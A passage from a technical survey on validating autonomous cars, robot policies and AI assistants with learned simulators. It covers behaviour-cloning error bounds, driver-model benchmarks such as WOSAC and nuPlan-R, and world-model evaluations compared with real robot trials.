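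The factor of *T* can be removed only if the total reward has a fixed limit and the set of candidate policies does not grow with the length of the run. A failure probability meets the first condition automatically. The second is reasonable if one network chooses the action at every step, but using a separate policy for each step makes $\ln|\Pi|$ proportional to *T*, which brings the factor back.

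The real policy must also be one of the candidates, which is the condition that models of people are least likely to meet. If even the best candidate disagrees with the expert at a fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps, the bound for ordinary cloning that counts wrong actions again contains a term $R\,T\varepsilon$, which Foster and colleagues describe as tight in general. They avoid the factor of *T* by assuming that some candidate is close to the expert under a stricter measure of distance between whole runs. But if there is a small mismatch at every step, that distance usually grows with *T*, so the assumption is harder to meet for longer runs.

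Experts who act at random are harder to imitate. In the worst case the loss falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and Foster and colleagues prove that no method, even one that can question the expert, can improve on this rate for every problem. This rate is too pessimistic for rare failures, because their bound contains a variance no larger than that of the total reward, and a yes-or-no outcome with probability *P* has a variance of at most *P*.

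### What the Hellinger distance allows for rare failures

A direct argument gives the consequence for any failure. Let *A* be the set of failing rollouts, with real probability *P*(*A*) and modelled probability *Q*(*A*). Restricting the integral to *A* can only make it smaller, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives $\int_A\sqrt{pq} \le \sqrt{P(A)Q(A)}$. Therefore

$$H^2 \;\ge\; \int_A(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2 \;\ge\; \big(\sqrt{P(A)}-\sqrt{Q(A)}\big)^2,$$

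and so

$$P(A) \le \big(\sqrt{Q(A)}+H\big)^2.$$

If the model assigns a failure zero probability, its real probability can still be as high as $H^2$. This bound is nearly tight. Suppose a fraction *h* of real runs fail, and the model omits them but gives all other runs the correct relative probabilities. Then $H^2$ is only slightly larger than *h*.

For rare events, the Hellinger bound is far tighter than a bound from total variation, which can be as large as about *H*. If $H^2$ is 1 in 100,000, the total variation bound allows an error of about 0.003 in the failure probability. With the Hellinger bound, a failure that has probability 1 in 100,000 under the model has a real probability of at most 4 in 100,000.

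Getting $H^2$ that low takes a lot of data. With a million candidate policies and $\delta$ = 1%, the learning bound is $36.8/n$, so reaching 1 in 100,000 takes 3.7 million recorded runs. The 487,000 training scenes in the Waymo dataset would give a bound of about 1 in 13,000. A network with a million 16-bit weights has $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, each a candidate policy, so by the same formula it would need about two trillion runs to reach 1 in 100,000. This is a worst-case figure, and trained networks usually do much better, but a safety argument could not use the theorem to show that.

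Counting failures directly needs only about 300,000 failure-free runs to support a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. Recordings of other drivers can be collected without putting the system under test on the road, and one small value of $H^2$ covers every kind of failure. However, the theorem compares the clone with the real driver in the surroundings where the recordings were made. Putting a new automated car next to that driver changes the surroundings, so the bound no longer applies as it stands.

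### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Suppose a machine steers by a fixed rule and its clone steers 0.001 degrees further to the left. The two never choose the same angle, so the total variation distance between their actions is 1, and $H^2$ reaches its maximum of 2. The bounds still hold but are useless, because the errors over 100 steps sum to 100.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this is normal for continuous, deterministic actions. They consider functions on an interval whose slope never exceeds 1. From *n* exact samples, a learner can recover such a function to within an error of order 1/*n*, but its predictions will almost never match the true values exactly. Ross and Bagnell's bound and the bound from log loss both require exact matches to be common, so neither applies.

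Learners can make the average distance between the clone's actions and the expert's small on the recordings, but Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this distance can grow exponentially during a run. Their main theorem assumes apparently favourable conditions. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and the effects of any disturbance die out exponentially, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. The clone must also be smooth, must react only to the current state, and may add random noise only if the noise is the same in every state. Even under these conditions, there are problems in which the clone's error over a run of $T$ steps is at least $1.05^T$ times the best achievable error on the recordings, until it reaches a fixed ceiling. For 100 steps, this factor is about 130.

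The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings. In a two-coordinate version, *x* is a sideways offset that the expert keeps at zero, and *y* is a second quantity that varies. At each step, one system multiplies *x* by 1.5 and the other multiplies it by −0.875, and both then add 0.75*y*. The first system is stable without any control because *y* responds to *x* and pushes *x* back toward zero. The expert cancels the 0.75*y* term, and a clone that matches the recordings learns to do the same. This removes the push that kept the first system stable.

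The clone now needs a correction *ax* for the sideways offset, but the recordings contain no offsets from which to learn *a*. The first system multiplies each offset by 1.5 + *a*, and the second by −0.875 + *a*. Each system's expert knows the right value of *a*, which is −1.5 in the first and 0.875 in the second. The best compromise between them is about −0.31, which makes offsets grow by 19% per step in both systems. An initial error of one millimetre becomes nearly a metre after 40 steps. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained networks on a problem of this kind, the closed-loop error rose during training while the error on held-out recordings fell.

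They prove that if the system may be unstable without control and its state has enough dimensions, the clone's error can grow exponentially whatever method the learner uses. But if the expert stabilises the system and the recorded states are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, the error of a smooth clone grows at most in proportion to *T*. Knowing the dynamics also helps, because the engineer can then reject any policy that fails to stabilise them. A tester with a good physical model of a car could run this check on a cloned driver.

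These results matter more for models of machines than for models of people. Human steering varies from moment to moment, so the real and modelled distributions can overlap. Suppose both are Gaussian with the same spread, and the model's mean is off by a hundredth of a standard deviation in every situation. The one-step total variation distance is 0.004, so the sum over 100 steps is 0.4. The squared Hellinger distance for the whole run is 0.0025, so a failure with zero probability under the model has a real probability of at most 0.25%. This bound requires the error to stay that small in every situation the run reaches, including those that real drivers seldom get into.

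### Chunks, delays and rounded actions

The exponential lower bound for stable systems applies only to cloned policies that choose a new action at every step based on the latest observation. A policy that uses action chunking instead chooses several actions at once and carries them out before observing the system again.

A short calculation shows the effect. Assume that one step of the dynamics never enlarges a difference between two states or two actions, and that the clone's planned actions differ from the expert's by at most the current offset *D* plus a small learning error. Without chunks, the old offset and the new action error can add up to 2*D* after one step, so the offset can double each time. With chunks of *k* steps, all *k* actions depend on the offset at the start of the chunk, which can therefore grow to at most about (*k* + 1)*D* by the end. Over a run of *T* steps the growth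 factor falls from $2^T$ to

$$(k+1)^{T/k}.$$

For 100 steps, the bound falls from about $10^{30}$ to 26 billion with chunks of ten, and to 2,601 with chunks of fifty. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) prove this bound in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, and prove that it is tight for chunked policies. They also show that the same bound holds for a policy that chooses a new action at every step from an observation *k* steps old. The benefit therefore comes from acting on older states, which contain less accumulated error, and does not require making fewer decisions.

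Their robot experiments partly support this. Policies that acted on the current observation succeeded 69% of the time on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 89% for chunked policies and 94% for delayed ones. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, chunked policies succeeded 75% of the time and delayed ones 52%. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the difference to chunked policies learning several time lags at once, which works like averaging an ensemble.

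Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, obtain a stronger result by assuming that disturbances die out exponentially without any control, whereas the calculation above allows them to persist forever. If the chunks are long enough, the squared error over the run is at most a constant times the squared error on the recordings, however long the run. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's stability constants. The policy has to carry out the whole chunk, so predicting ten actions and using only one does not help.

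For systems that are unstable without control, Zhang and colleagues instead change the data by adding small random disturbances while the expert is acting and recording the corrections. This avoids the lower bound, which applies only to undisturbed recordings. Like DAgger, this method suits models of machines better than models of the public. Chunks also have a drawback in validation, because a simulated driver who commits to a full second of movement cannot react to anything the system under test does during that second.

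Rounding actions to a finite set, as token-based traffic models do, makes exact matches possible again. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, analyse cloning with log loss on rounded actions. For random experts and rewards of up to 1 per step, they bound the loss, up to a constant, by

$$T\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + T^2\varepsilon_q,$$

where $\varepsilon_q$ is the average rounding error. More recordings reduce the first term but not the second. As a share of the largest possible reward, *T*, rounding contributes up to $T\varepsilon_q$, so halving the width of the bins allows runs twice as long for the same error.

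This polynomial growth again requires stable dynamics. The expert's rounded policy must also be one of the candidates, and every candidate must give nearly the same probabilities to each rounded action in nearby states. This last condition rules out the behaviour behind the exponential bound, in which a tiny offset leads to systematically different actions. For deterministic experts, a looser version of the condition is enough if the bins have a fixed small width. Cao and Xie warn against replacing such bins with a set of actions learned from the data. In their example, the learned set has a tiny average rounding error on the expert's runs, but the policy that uses it loses a constant fraction of the total reward.

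### From average distance to collisions

The results for continuous actions concern average distances, or costs that change gradually with the state. A collision is different, because a gap of one centimetre and an overlap of one centimetre are nearly the same state but fall on opposite sides of the requirement. A safety margin makes it possible to translate the results. Pair each real run with a simulated run from the same start, and let *G* be the smallest gap between the two cars during a run. The real cars can touch only if the simulated gap is at most *m* or the two gaps differ by more than *m*, so

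$$P(G_{\text{real}} \le 0) \le P(G_{\text{model}} \le m) + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(G_{\text{real}}-G_{\text{model}})^2\big]}{m^2}.$$

The last term comes from Chebyshev's inequality. With a margin of half a metre and a typical error of one centimetre, the term is 0.0004, which is forty times a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. To bring it down to that rate, the typical error in the smallest gap would have to be about 1.6 millimetres. A guarantee that the error never exceeds half a metre would remove the term, but the theorems on continuous actions bound only the average error.

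### Why tails are so sensitive

A model can have a small error in failure probability and still be badly wrong about a rare failure. Suppose a run fails only if a disturbance, such as a gust, exceeds 5 units. Disturbances are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 1.2, but the engineer fits the standard deviation as 1.0.

| Failure needs a disturbance above | Modelled probability | Real probability | Understated by a factor of |
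|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.8% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 4.6 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 2,300 | 14 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 65,000 | 54 |

The same mistake has little effect on the estimated probability of common failures but understates that of the rarest failure about fiftyfold. In the last row, the absolute error is only about 0.000015, far below the total variation distance of 0.088 between the two Gaussians. The step-by-step bound therefore holds, but it does not rule out a fiftyfold underestimate.

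At a threshold of 5, each 1% error in the standard deviation changes the failure probability by about 26%. To be 95% confident that the estimate is not too low by more than a factor of two, the engineer would need to know the standard deviation to within about 2.8%, which takes about 2,500 independent observations. That many observations should be easy to collect, but the calculation assumes that the distribution is exactly Gaussian out to five standard deviations, and probably none of the observations would be large enough to check this.

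A bound on the *ratio* of the two densities would preserve small probabilities. If the real density of the next state is never more than $1+\eta$ times the modelled density, then

$$P_{\text{fail}}^{\text{real}} \le (1+\eta)^T\,P_{\text{fail}}^{\text{model}},$$

because the probability of a rollout is a product over its steps. With $\eta$ = 0.01 and 100 steps, the real failure probability is at most 2.7 times the modelled one, however rare the failure. A model with too little noise cannot meet this condition. In the gust example the ratio is already 38 at a disturbance of 5, and it grows without limit beyond that. If the engineer makes the opposite mistake and uses 1.2 when the truth is 1.0, the ratio is never more than 1.2. For a run with one such disturbance, the real failure probability is then at most 1.2 times the simulated one.

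## Experiments on learned drivers and simulated users

The mathematical bounds compare a model with the true distribution of human behaviour, which nobody knows. In practice, experimenters ask whether the system under test would get the same verdict with learned agents as with real people. Because they can seldom put an untested car among real drivers, most studies compare the same car's scores in several kinds of simulated traffic. The system under test is usually a planner, the part of the driving software that chooses the car's path.

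### Replayed, rule-based and learned traffic

In log replay, every other road user repeats its recorded movements whatever the tested car does. The replay is realistic until the tested car departs from the recording. Suppose the recorded car drove at a steady 15 metres per second with another car following 20 metres behind. If the tested car brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the replayed car runs into it after about 3.7 seconds, although a real driver would have slowed down. Replay can also make a planner look better than it is. If a recorded driver braked to let the original car in, the gap opens in the replay even if the tested car never signals or edges forward.

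Rule-based drivers do react. The most common is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration to

$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{k} - a\,(g^*/g)^2,$$

where *v* is its speed, $v_0$ its desired speed, *g* the gap to the car in front and $g^*$ the gap it wants to keep. The constants *a* and *k* set how hard it accelerates and how it eases off near the desired speed. An IDM car follows the centre of its lane and reacts only to the car in front. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, show an IDM car at a junction following its lane straight into the tested car's path, and another taking the right of way as if the tested car were not there. Rahmani and colleagues note that popular simulators such as SUMO and CARLA typically use either simple rules or replay.

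Learned drivers can respond to everything in the scene, but they are reliable only in situations similar to their training data, and an unusual planner creates situations unlike that data. They also have to keep reacting throughout a run. In eight-second runs by Peng and colleagues, a learned model that fixed all its movements at the start had an 8.9% collision rate with the tested car, compared with 1.45% for one that kept updating them.

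### Accurate predictions, bad driving

Open-loop testing compares a model's predictions with recorded actions, so it needs little computation and no simulator. However, a model can do very well on this test and still be unable to drive. Nechyba (1998), in *Learning and Validation of Human Control Strategies*, fitted two linear steering models to one person's driving in a simulator. The first used the shape of the road ahead, and the second used only the last three steering angles. The second model's typical error was 0.0007 radians, less than a tenth of the first model's 0.0097. But the second model essentially repeated the last angle, so it could not follow a bend, while the first steered stably. The same causal confusion makes cloned drivers copy their previous action.

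Models with identical errors can also behave differently. Nechyba gives three linear models that fit the same six data points from a known process equally well. Over 300 steps, a disturbance shrinks to about a tenth of its size in the real process but grows elevenfold in one of the models.

Nechyba therefore compared whole simulated drives with the person's own, using a statistical similarity score, where 1 means identical. Neural networks with smooth pedal commands scored at most 0.16 for four drivers. A model that chose pedal actions at random, with learned probabilities, scored between 0.45 and 0.58. The networks were more stable, and Nechyba suggested them as a starting point for controlling real vehicles, but suggested the random model for simulating people. A tester who wants realistic traffic needs the random model, even though it drives less well.

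Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, ran a similar test with real traffic. They argue that a single measure of distance error can miss a collision, because a path that hits a car in the next lane may be only slightly to one side of the path the person drove. They first check which manoeuvre the model performs, then how it performs it.

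Siebinga and colleagues tested a model that assumes each driver balances speed, lane position, staying on the road and avoiding other cars, with weights inferred from that driver's recorded movements. They took 5,581 changes into the left lane from drone recordings of German motorways, but the fitting procedure failed on 2,302. They put each of the remaining 3,279 simulated drivers back into the scene it had learned from, with perfect knowledge of how the surrounding cars would move. Every real driver had changed lanes safely. Of the simulated drivers, 40.2% changed lanes, 26.7% collided, 15.0% left the road and 18.1% stayed in lane behind another car. Those that changed lanes did so later than people do, with less time left before a potential collision.

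The model planned only a fifth of a second ahead, or about six metres at the speeds in the recordings, which may explain many of the crashes. These figures should therefore not be applied to newer traffic models. But the test is easy to copy, and it starts from the most favourable conditions a driver model could have.

### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

The best-known closed-loop test of learned traffic is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC). For each scene, a model receives the map and about a second of recorded movement, and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) lists the nine quantities that the challenge compares with the recording. Four describe a road user's motion (speed, acceleration and their angular equivalents), three concern other road users (distance to the nearest one, collisions and time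 to collision), and two concern the road (distance to its edge and whether the user leaves it).

For each quantity, the 32 rollouts form a distribution, and the score depends on the likelihood of the recorded value under that distribution. If a car was recorded travelling at 10 metres per second at some moment, and 8 of the 32 rollouts have it at about that speed, the likelihood is roughly a quarter. A model therefore scores higher if its rollouts are spread over everything a driver might plausibly do. The realism score is a weighted average over the nine quantities.

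The score's practical range is narrow. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) applied the 2024 version to 1,000 busy scenes. Random motion scored 0.41, and the recorded future scored only 0.80. IDM traffic scored 0.67, and SMART, the token-based model that won the 2024 challenge, scored 0.74. Strong models now differ very little. Wang and colleagues (2026) measured 0.7630 for SMART and 0.7647 for CAT-K, which adds closed-loop fine-tuning.

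A higher score does not mean fewer unrealistic collisions. Wang and colleagues counted collisions among all moving road users and found at least one in 15.1% of SMART's scenes and 15.7% of CAT-K's. The recordings contain collisions in 5.2% of scenes, which is too high to be the real crash rate for nine seconds of traffic, so most of these are presumably errors in the recorded positions or sizes of vehicles. The same errors make it hard to check whether a model's collisions are as rare as real ones.

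Wang and colleagues' own method, which steers CAT-K away from collisions and violations during simulation, reduced the share of scenes with a collision to 10.8%, but its realism score fell from 0.765 to 0.719. They argue that the challenge rewards similarity to recordings in which the causes of some actions are missing. That may be part of the explanation, but steering also seems to have reduced variety. With plain CAT-K, the average rollout was 3.9 metres from the recorded path and the closest was 2.0 metres away. With steering, these distances were 3.5 and 3.3 metres. The closest rollout was then hardly better than the average, so the rollouts must have become much more alike, which is a serious drawback for a safety test.

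Eight seconds is also short. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 111 metres in that time, enough to cross one junction. If a model makes some car stop for no reason in 1% of eight-second runs, and the rate stays constant, 53% of ten-minute drives will include at least one such stop. The rate may well rise, because Wang and colleagues found that abnormal behaviour became more frequent as CAT-K's runs went on.

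### Giving up control of one car

In the challenge, the model normally controls every road user, including the car that made the recording, whereas in validation the planner controls that car. Schofield and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by running each scene twice, once with the learned model controlling everyone and once with the recording car repeating its real trajectory while the model controlled the rest. Human drivers had coped with that trajectory, so a good traffic model should cope with it too.

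The study used 4,393 Waymo scenes and three learned simulators. It counted a scene as a failure if the replay lowered the realism of either the whole scene or the other road users alone by more than 0.05. SMART had a realism score of 0.746 and failed in 0.6% of scenes. GUMP scored 0.702 and failed in 35.6%, while TrafficBots V1.5 scored 0.662 but failed in 16.7%. Choosing between GUMP and TrafficBots by realism score would therefore favour GUMP, which fails more often when it does not control one of the cars. In one TrafficBots scene, the recorded car stops as the light turns yellow and the simulated car behind drives into it, so a planner tested there would be penalised for stopping at the light.

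Schofield and colleagues attribute the difference to training. GUMP and TrafficBots learned from their own rollouts, in which they controlled every car and could make all of them cooperate. SMART learned to predict recorded movements, so it never had that control. The side effect is awkward because training on rollouts is the usual remedy for accumulating errors. This comparison is weak evidence for the explanation, since the three models differ in many other ways. A second experiment is more convincing because it changed only how TrafficBots was trained. When a random 10% of agents followed their recordings during training, the failure rate fell from 16.7% to 7.2%, and realism barely changed, from 0.662 to 0.655.

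The road users that matter most in validation are causal agents, those whose presence directly affects the tested car. The challenge scores only some road users in each scene and sometimes omits causal agents. Schofield and colleagues added them using an existing set of labels. For TrafficBots, replaying the tested car changed the realism of causal agents by 0.042, compared with 0.025 for the agents that the challenge normally scores. With both groups included, the failure rate rose to 24.8%.

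Even this is an easy test, because the replayed car drives exactly as a person did. A planner that brakes earlier or merges more slowly than people do would put the traffic model in situations further from its training data.

### Five planners in eight kinds of traffic

BehaviorBench, a benchmark by Distelzweig and colleagues, tests five planners in the loop with eight kinds of traffic, using two sets of 1,000 scenes from the Waymo data. One set is a random sample, and the other contains the most interactive scenes, judged by features such as crossing paths, close calls and the number of nearby road users.

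Two of the five planners, IDM and PDM, use rules. PDM tries 15 IDM paths with different target speeds and picks the best, but it cannot change lanes. SMART also serves as a planner. The fourth, called PPO after its training algorithm, learned by self-play, with copies of it driving all the cars during training. The fifth uses PDM by default and switches to PPO when none of PDM's paths works.

The traffic can be IDM, replay, SMART or copies of PPO. It can also come from another self-play network set to aggressive, normal, cautious or a mixture of the three. A run scores zero if the tested car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise the score depends on comfort and lane position. The table gives average scores out of 100 in the interactive scenes for six of the eight kinds of traffic.

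| Planner | IDM | Replay | SMART | PPO | Aggressive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 15.1 | 12.1 | 15.7 | 20.5 | 19.6 | 12.4 |
| PDM | 24.0 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 29.1 | 34.0 | 16.5 |
| SMART | 27.7 | 37.7 | 36.2 | 33.3 | 34.9 | 21.5 |
| PPO | 46.7 | 38.8 | 48.5 | 59.5 | 58.4 | 44.3 |
| PDM with PPO | 48.5 | 41.7 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 64.0 | 47.6 |

Each planner's score varies a great deal with the kind of traffic. PDM scores twice as high in aggressive traffic as in cautious traffic, because hesitant drivers block its way and it cannot go round them. But the planners rank in the same order in seven of the eight kinds of traffic. In the eighth, the top two swap places by 0.16 points, which is probably noise. In the random scenes, the order is the same in all eight.

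The choice of scenes affects the ranking more than the kind of traffic does. With every kind of traffic, PPO beats PDM in the interactive scenes but loses to it in the random ones.

In both sets of scenes, SMART gets its highest score with replayed traffic, while PPO and the combined planner get their lowest. This is probably because SMART imitates recorded drivers and so stays closer to the path the original driver took, which the replayed traffic was reacting to. In the interactive scenes, SMART is about one point behind PPO with replay and 22 points behind with the mixture of driving styles. Comparing planners only by replay would underrate those that drive well but differently from people.

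A stable ranking can also hide large differences in safety. Among copies of itself, the PPO planner caused almost no collisions at any stage of training. In IDM traffic, its collision rate was about ten times as high and did not fall steadily over 100 billion training steps. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the planner had overfitted to traffic made up of its own copies. A tester who validated it in that traffic would have seen almost no collisions.

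A tester could not have learned from the realism score how much the choice of traffic matters. IDM and aggressive traffic both score 0.67 for realism in the interactive scenes, but PDM gets 24 points with one kind of traffic and 34 with the other.

### When the ranking changes

Peng and colleagues did find a change in the ranking of planners. Their benchmark, nuPlan-R, replaces the IDM traffic in nuPlan, a widely used planning benchmark, with a learned diffusion model. The model controls the vehicles that interact most with the tested car, judged by distance, relative speed and direction, and the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. Peng and colleagues ran eight planners in both kinds of traffic, and also replayed the recorded human driver in the tested car's place. The score combines collisions, time to collision, progress and comfort.

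On a random set of scenes, all eight planners finished in the same order in both kinds of traffic. On the hard set, the order changed at the top:

| Planner in the hard scenes | Type | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules and learning | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner | Learned | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| IDM | Rules | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PlanTF | Learned | 60.3 | 73.4 |
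| RasterModel | Learned | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| UrbanDriver | Learned | 49.1 | 55.7 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 42.8 | 46.1 |
| Recorded human driver | Replay | 68.8 | 85.9 |

PlanTF rises from fifth to second and Diffusion-Planner from third to first, while both versions of PDM fall behind them. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that the old benchmark favoured rule-based planners and the new one is fairer. The last row gives this some support. The human's drive was acceptable in reality, so its score of 68.8 in IDM traffic must partly reflect unrealistic traffic. But the replayed human cannot react to anything, which also lowers the score, and many of the surrounding vehicles in nuPlan-R follow the same recording as the human, which raises the score there.

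The learned planners may also have an advantage in learned traffic. They and the traffic model were probably trained on the same kind of recordings, and Diffusion-Planner uses the same type of network as the traffic model. As with self-play, a planner may do well because the other cars behave like those it was trained with. Not every learned planner benefits, though, as RasterModel does slightly worse in learned traffic. The new ranking also depends on the measure. By the share of scenes without a major failure, PDM-Closed (80.9%) is still slightly ahead of PlanTF (79.4%) in learned traffic.

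The gaps between planners help reconcile the two benchmarks. In BehaviorBench's interactive scenes, PPO's lead over PDM varies from 18 to 30 points depending on the traffic. In nuPlan-R's hard scenes, changing the traffic moves PlanTF from 15 points behind PDM-Closed to 6 points ahead, a shift of 21 points. The choice of agent model shifts relative scores by more than ten points in both benchmarks, but it reverses the order only in nuPlan-R, where the gap was smaller than the shift. A tester can trust a large lead that holds across several kinds of traffic more than a small lead in one.

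An absolute safety claim is more vulnerable to errors in the traffic model than a ranking is, because it requires the correct score and not just the correct order. Neither benchmark tests the planners among real people, so the results can't show which traffic model gives the correct score. If collision rates differ by a factor of ten between traffic models, at least one model is badly wrong. Similar rates would not prove the models right, because they could all share a fault that comes from the recordings.

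### Simulated users

Developers of AI assistants face the same problem when a language model plays the user. They give the model a goal, such as changing a flight, and let it converse with the assistant under test. Recorded user messages would have the same weakness as log replay, because the conversation is a closed loop. Once the assistant asks a question that the original assistant didn't ask, the next recorded message no longer fits.

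A simulated user that reacts can still bias the result by being too helpful. Suppose assistant A completes 95% of tasks when the user gives full details at the start and 40% otherwise, while assistant B completes 85% and 70%. If 60% of real users give full details, A succeeds 73% of the time and B 79%. If 95% of simulated users give them, A appears to succeed 92% of the time and B 84%. Both scores are too high and the worse assistant ranks first, even though every simulated conversation might look natural to a reader.

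The self-play results also suggest that when the same language model plays both the user and the assistant, the two may interpret each other's messages more accurately than either would interpret a person's. Using several different models as users would help reveal this problem, just as it helps to test a planner in several kinds of traffic.

For many assistants, developers can give the same tasks to real and simulated users and compare the scores and rankings, an experiment that is too dangerous with cars. However, they would need about 800 conversations with real users for each assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting the real difference between A and B at the 5% significance level.

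## Experiments on learned dynamics and sensor models

A robot arm on a table can fail without hurting anyone, so researchers can run the same policy in simulation and on the real machine and compare the results. The policy is the system under test, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Much of this work uses *world models*, learned simulators that predict what happens after an agent acts, usually as video.

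### One network for motion and camera

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, begin with separate transition and observation models and then replace both with one network. Their method is now known as WorldGym. The network takes the recent camera frames and the next actions, and generates the frames that follow. A perfect network would draw each frame from

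$$p(o_{t+1}\mid o_{1:t},a_{1:t})=\sum_{s_t,\,s_{t+1}} p(s_t\mid o_{1:t},a_{1:t-1})\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,p(o_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1}).$$

The first factor infers the present state from past frames, the second is the transition model, and the third is the observation model. The network never computes them separately, because training only compares its output frames with recorded ones.

A simulator that generates video with a neural network spares engineers from modelling cloth, liquids and lighting by hand. But it does not store the positions of objects, so if a cup disappears from the video, the tester cannot tell whether it fell off the table or the network failed to draw it. A program also cannot check a safety requirement against the state, so a person or another network has to judge the video.

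A run starts from one real image of the scene and an instruction. The policy chooses actions, the world model generates the frames that would follow, and the policy receives those frames as if they came from its cameras. This repeats until the run ends, after at most 40 steps in *World-Gymnast* (2026). A vision-language model then judges whether the robot completed the task. *World-Gymnast* takes the majority of five such judgements.

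The judge also makes mistakes. When Quevedo and colleagues gave GPT-4o real robot videos of completed tasks, it recognised only 81% of them as successes. A majority vote of five independent judgements would miss about 5% instead of 19%, but the same network given the same frames probably repeats many of its mistakes. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) follows WorldGym's released code in showing the judge only frames 0, 20 and 40. Those frames are enough to tell whether a bowl ended up on a plate, but they would not show a gripper that struck someone's hand at frame 10 and had moved away by frame 20.

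The generated video must also depend on the actions, since a world model that ignores them gives every policy the same success rate. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored how closely the generated arm followed the correct path, with higher scores being better. A network without action input scored 0.158. Feeding in the actions through attention raised the score only to 0.162, while drawing the arm's future positions as an image aligned with the video raised it to 0.353.

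### Google DeepMind's Veo study

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, December 2025) reports the most extensive comparison with real robots. The team fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings. Given the current image and a sequence of future arm poses, the model generates matching views from four cameras: one above the table, one at the side and one on each wrist. The team tested eight checkpoints, or saved versions, of a policy for a two-armed robot and checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials.

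The main test used five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. Varying the objects' positions, the background and the wording of the instructions produced 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions had typos and others were in Spanish. Each simulated run lasted eight seconds, and human judges marked it as a success or a failure.

The simulator ranked the checkpoints accurately, and predicted and real success rates had a strong linear correlation. The predicted rates were lower than the real ones, however. The study measures the correlation with Pearson's coefficient *r*, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line. It measures errors in ranking with the mean maximum rank violation,

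$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\;|R_i-R_j|\;\mathbf 1\{\text{the simulator orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}\},$$

where $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy *i*. If three policies really succeed 80%, 60% and 50% of the time and the simulator swaps the last two, the violations are 0, 0.1 and 0.1, and the MMRV is 0.067. Swapping two nearly equal policies therefore costs little. This is sensible, because real trials cannot order such policies reliably either. With 80 trials, the standard error for a policy that succeeds half the time is 5.6 percentage points.

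Choromanski and colleagues then changed the scenes in ways the policies had not encountered in training. An image editor added a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, and the researchers rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. For the best checkpoint, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and the unfamiliar objects most. The correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06. With only four kinds of change, though, two unrelated sets of normally distributed numbers would correlate at least this strongly about 7% of the time. The videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a familiar banana instead.

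The last experiment searched for unsafe behaviour. A language model filtered generated scenes, keeping those with a hazard and an ambiguous request, where only running the policy would show whether it acted safely. In one scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand on the way. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

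This is good evidence for using a world model in falsification, but it is little help in estimating how often the robot is unsafe. Reproducing selected failures doesn't measure what share of simulated failures are false or what share of real failures the simulator misses.

### High correlations and wrong success rates

Pearson's *r* does not change if every predicted rate is halved or lowered by 20 points, so it cannot detect such errors, which are large in the WorldGym results. Quevedo and colleagues tested OpenVLA, an open-source robot policy that had also supplied some of the world model's training data, and worse policies made by adding random noise to OpenVLA's actions. The true rates come from LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator that the world model had learned to imitate, not from real robots.

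| Policy | Tasks | True success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA | Object | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA | Long | 47% | 16% |
| OpenVLA, noise 0.1 | All | 9% | 50% |
| OpenVLA, noise 0.2 | All | 6% | 28% |
| OpenVLA, noise 0.5 | All | 0% | 12% |

The predictions for the first four rows are 16 to 31 points too low, and those for the three noisy policies are 12 to 41 points too high. Within each group, however, the predictions are in the correct order, with correlations of 0.98 for the first group and 0.96 for the second.

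When the two groups are combined, the correlation over all seven rows falls to 0.62. Averaged over the four sets of tasks, the original policy succeeds 67% of the time and the least noisy of the other policies 9%, but the world model predicts 42% and 50%. The standard error of the second prediction is 15 points, so the reversed order may be due to chance, but the predictions still don't show the true gap of 58 points.

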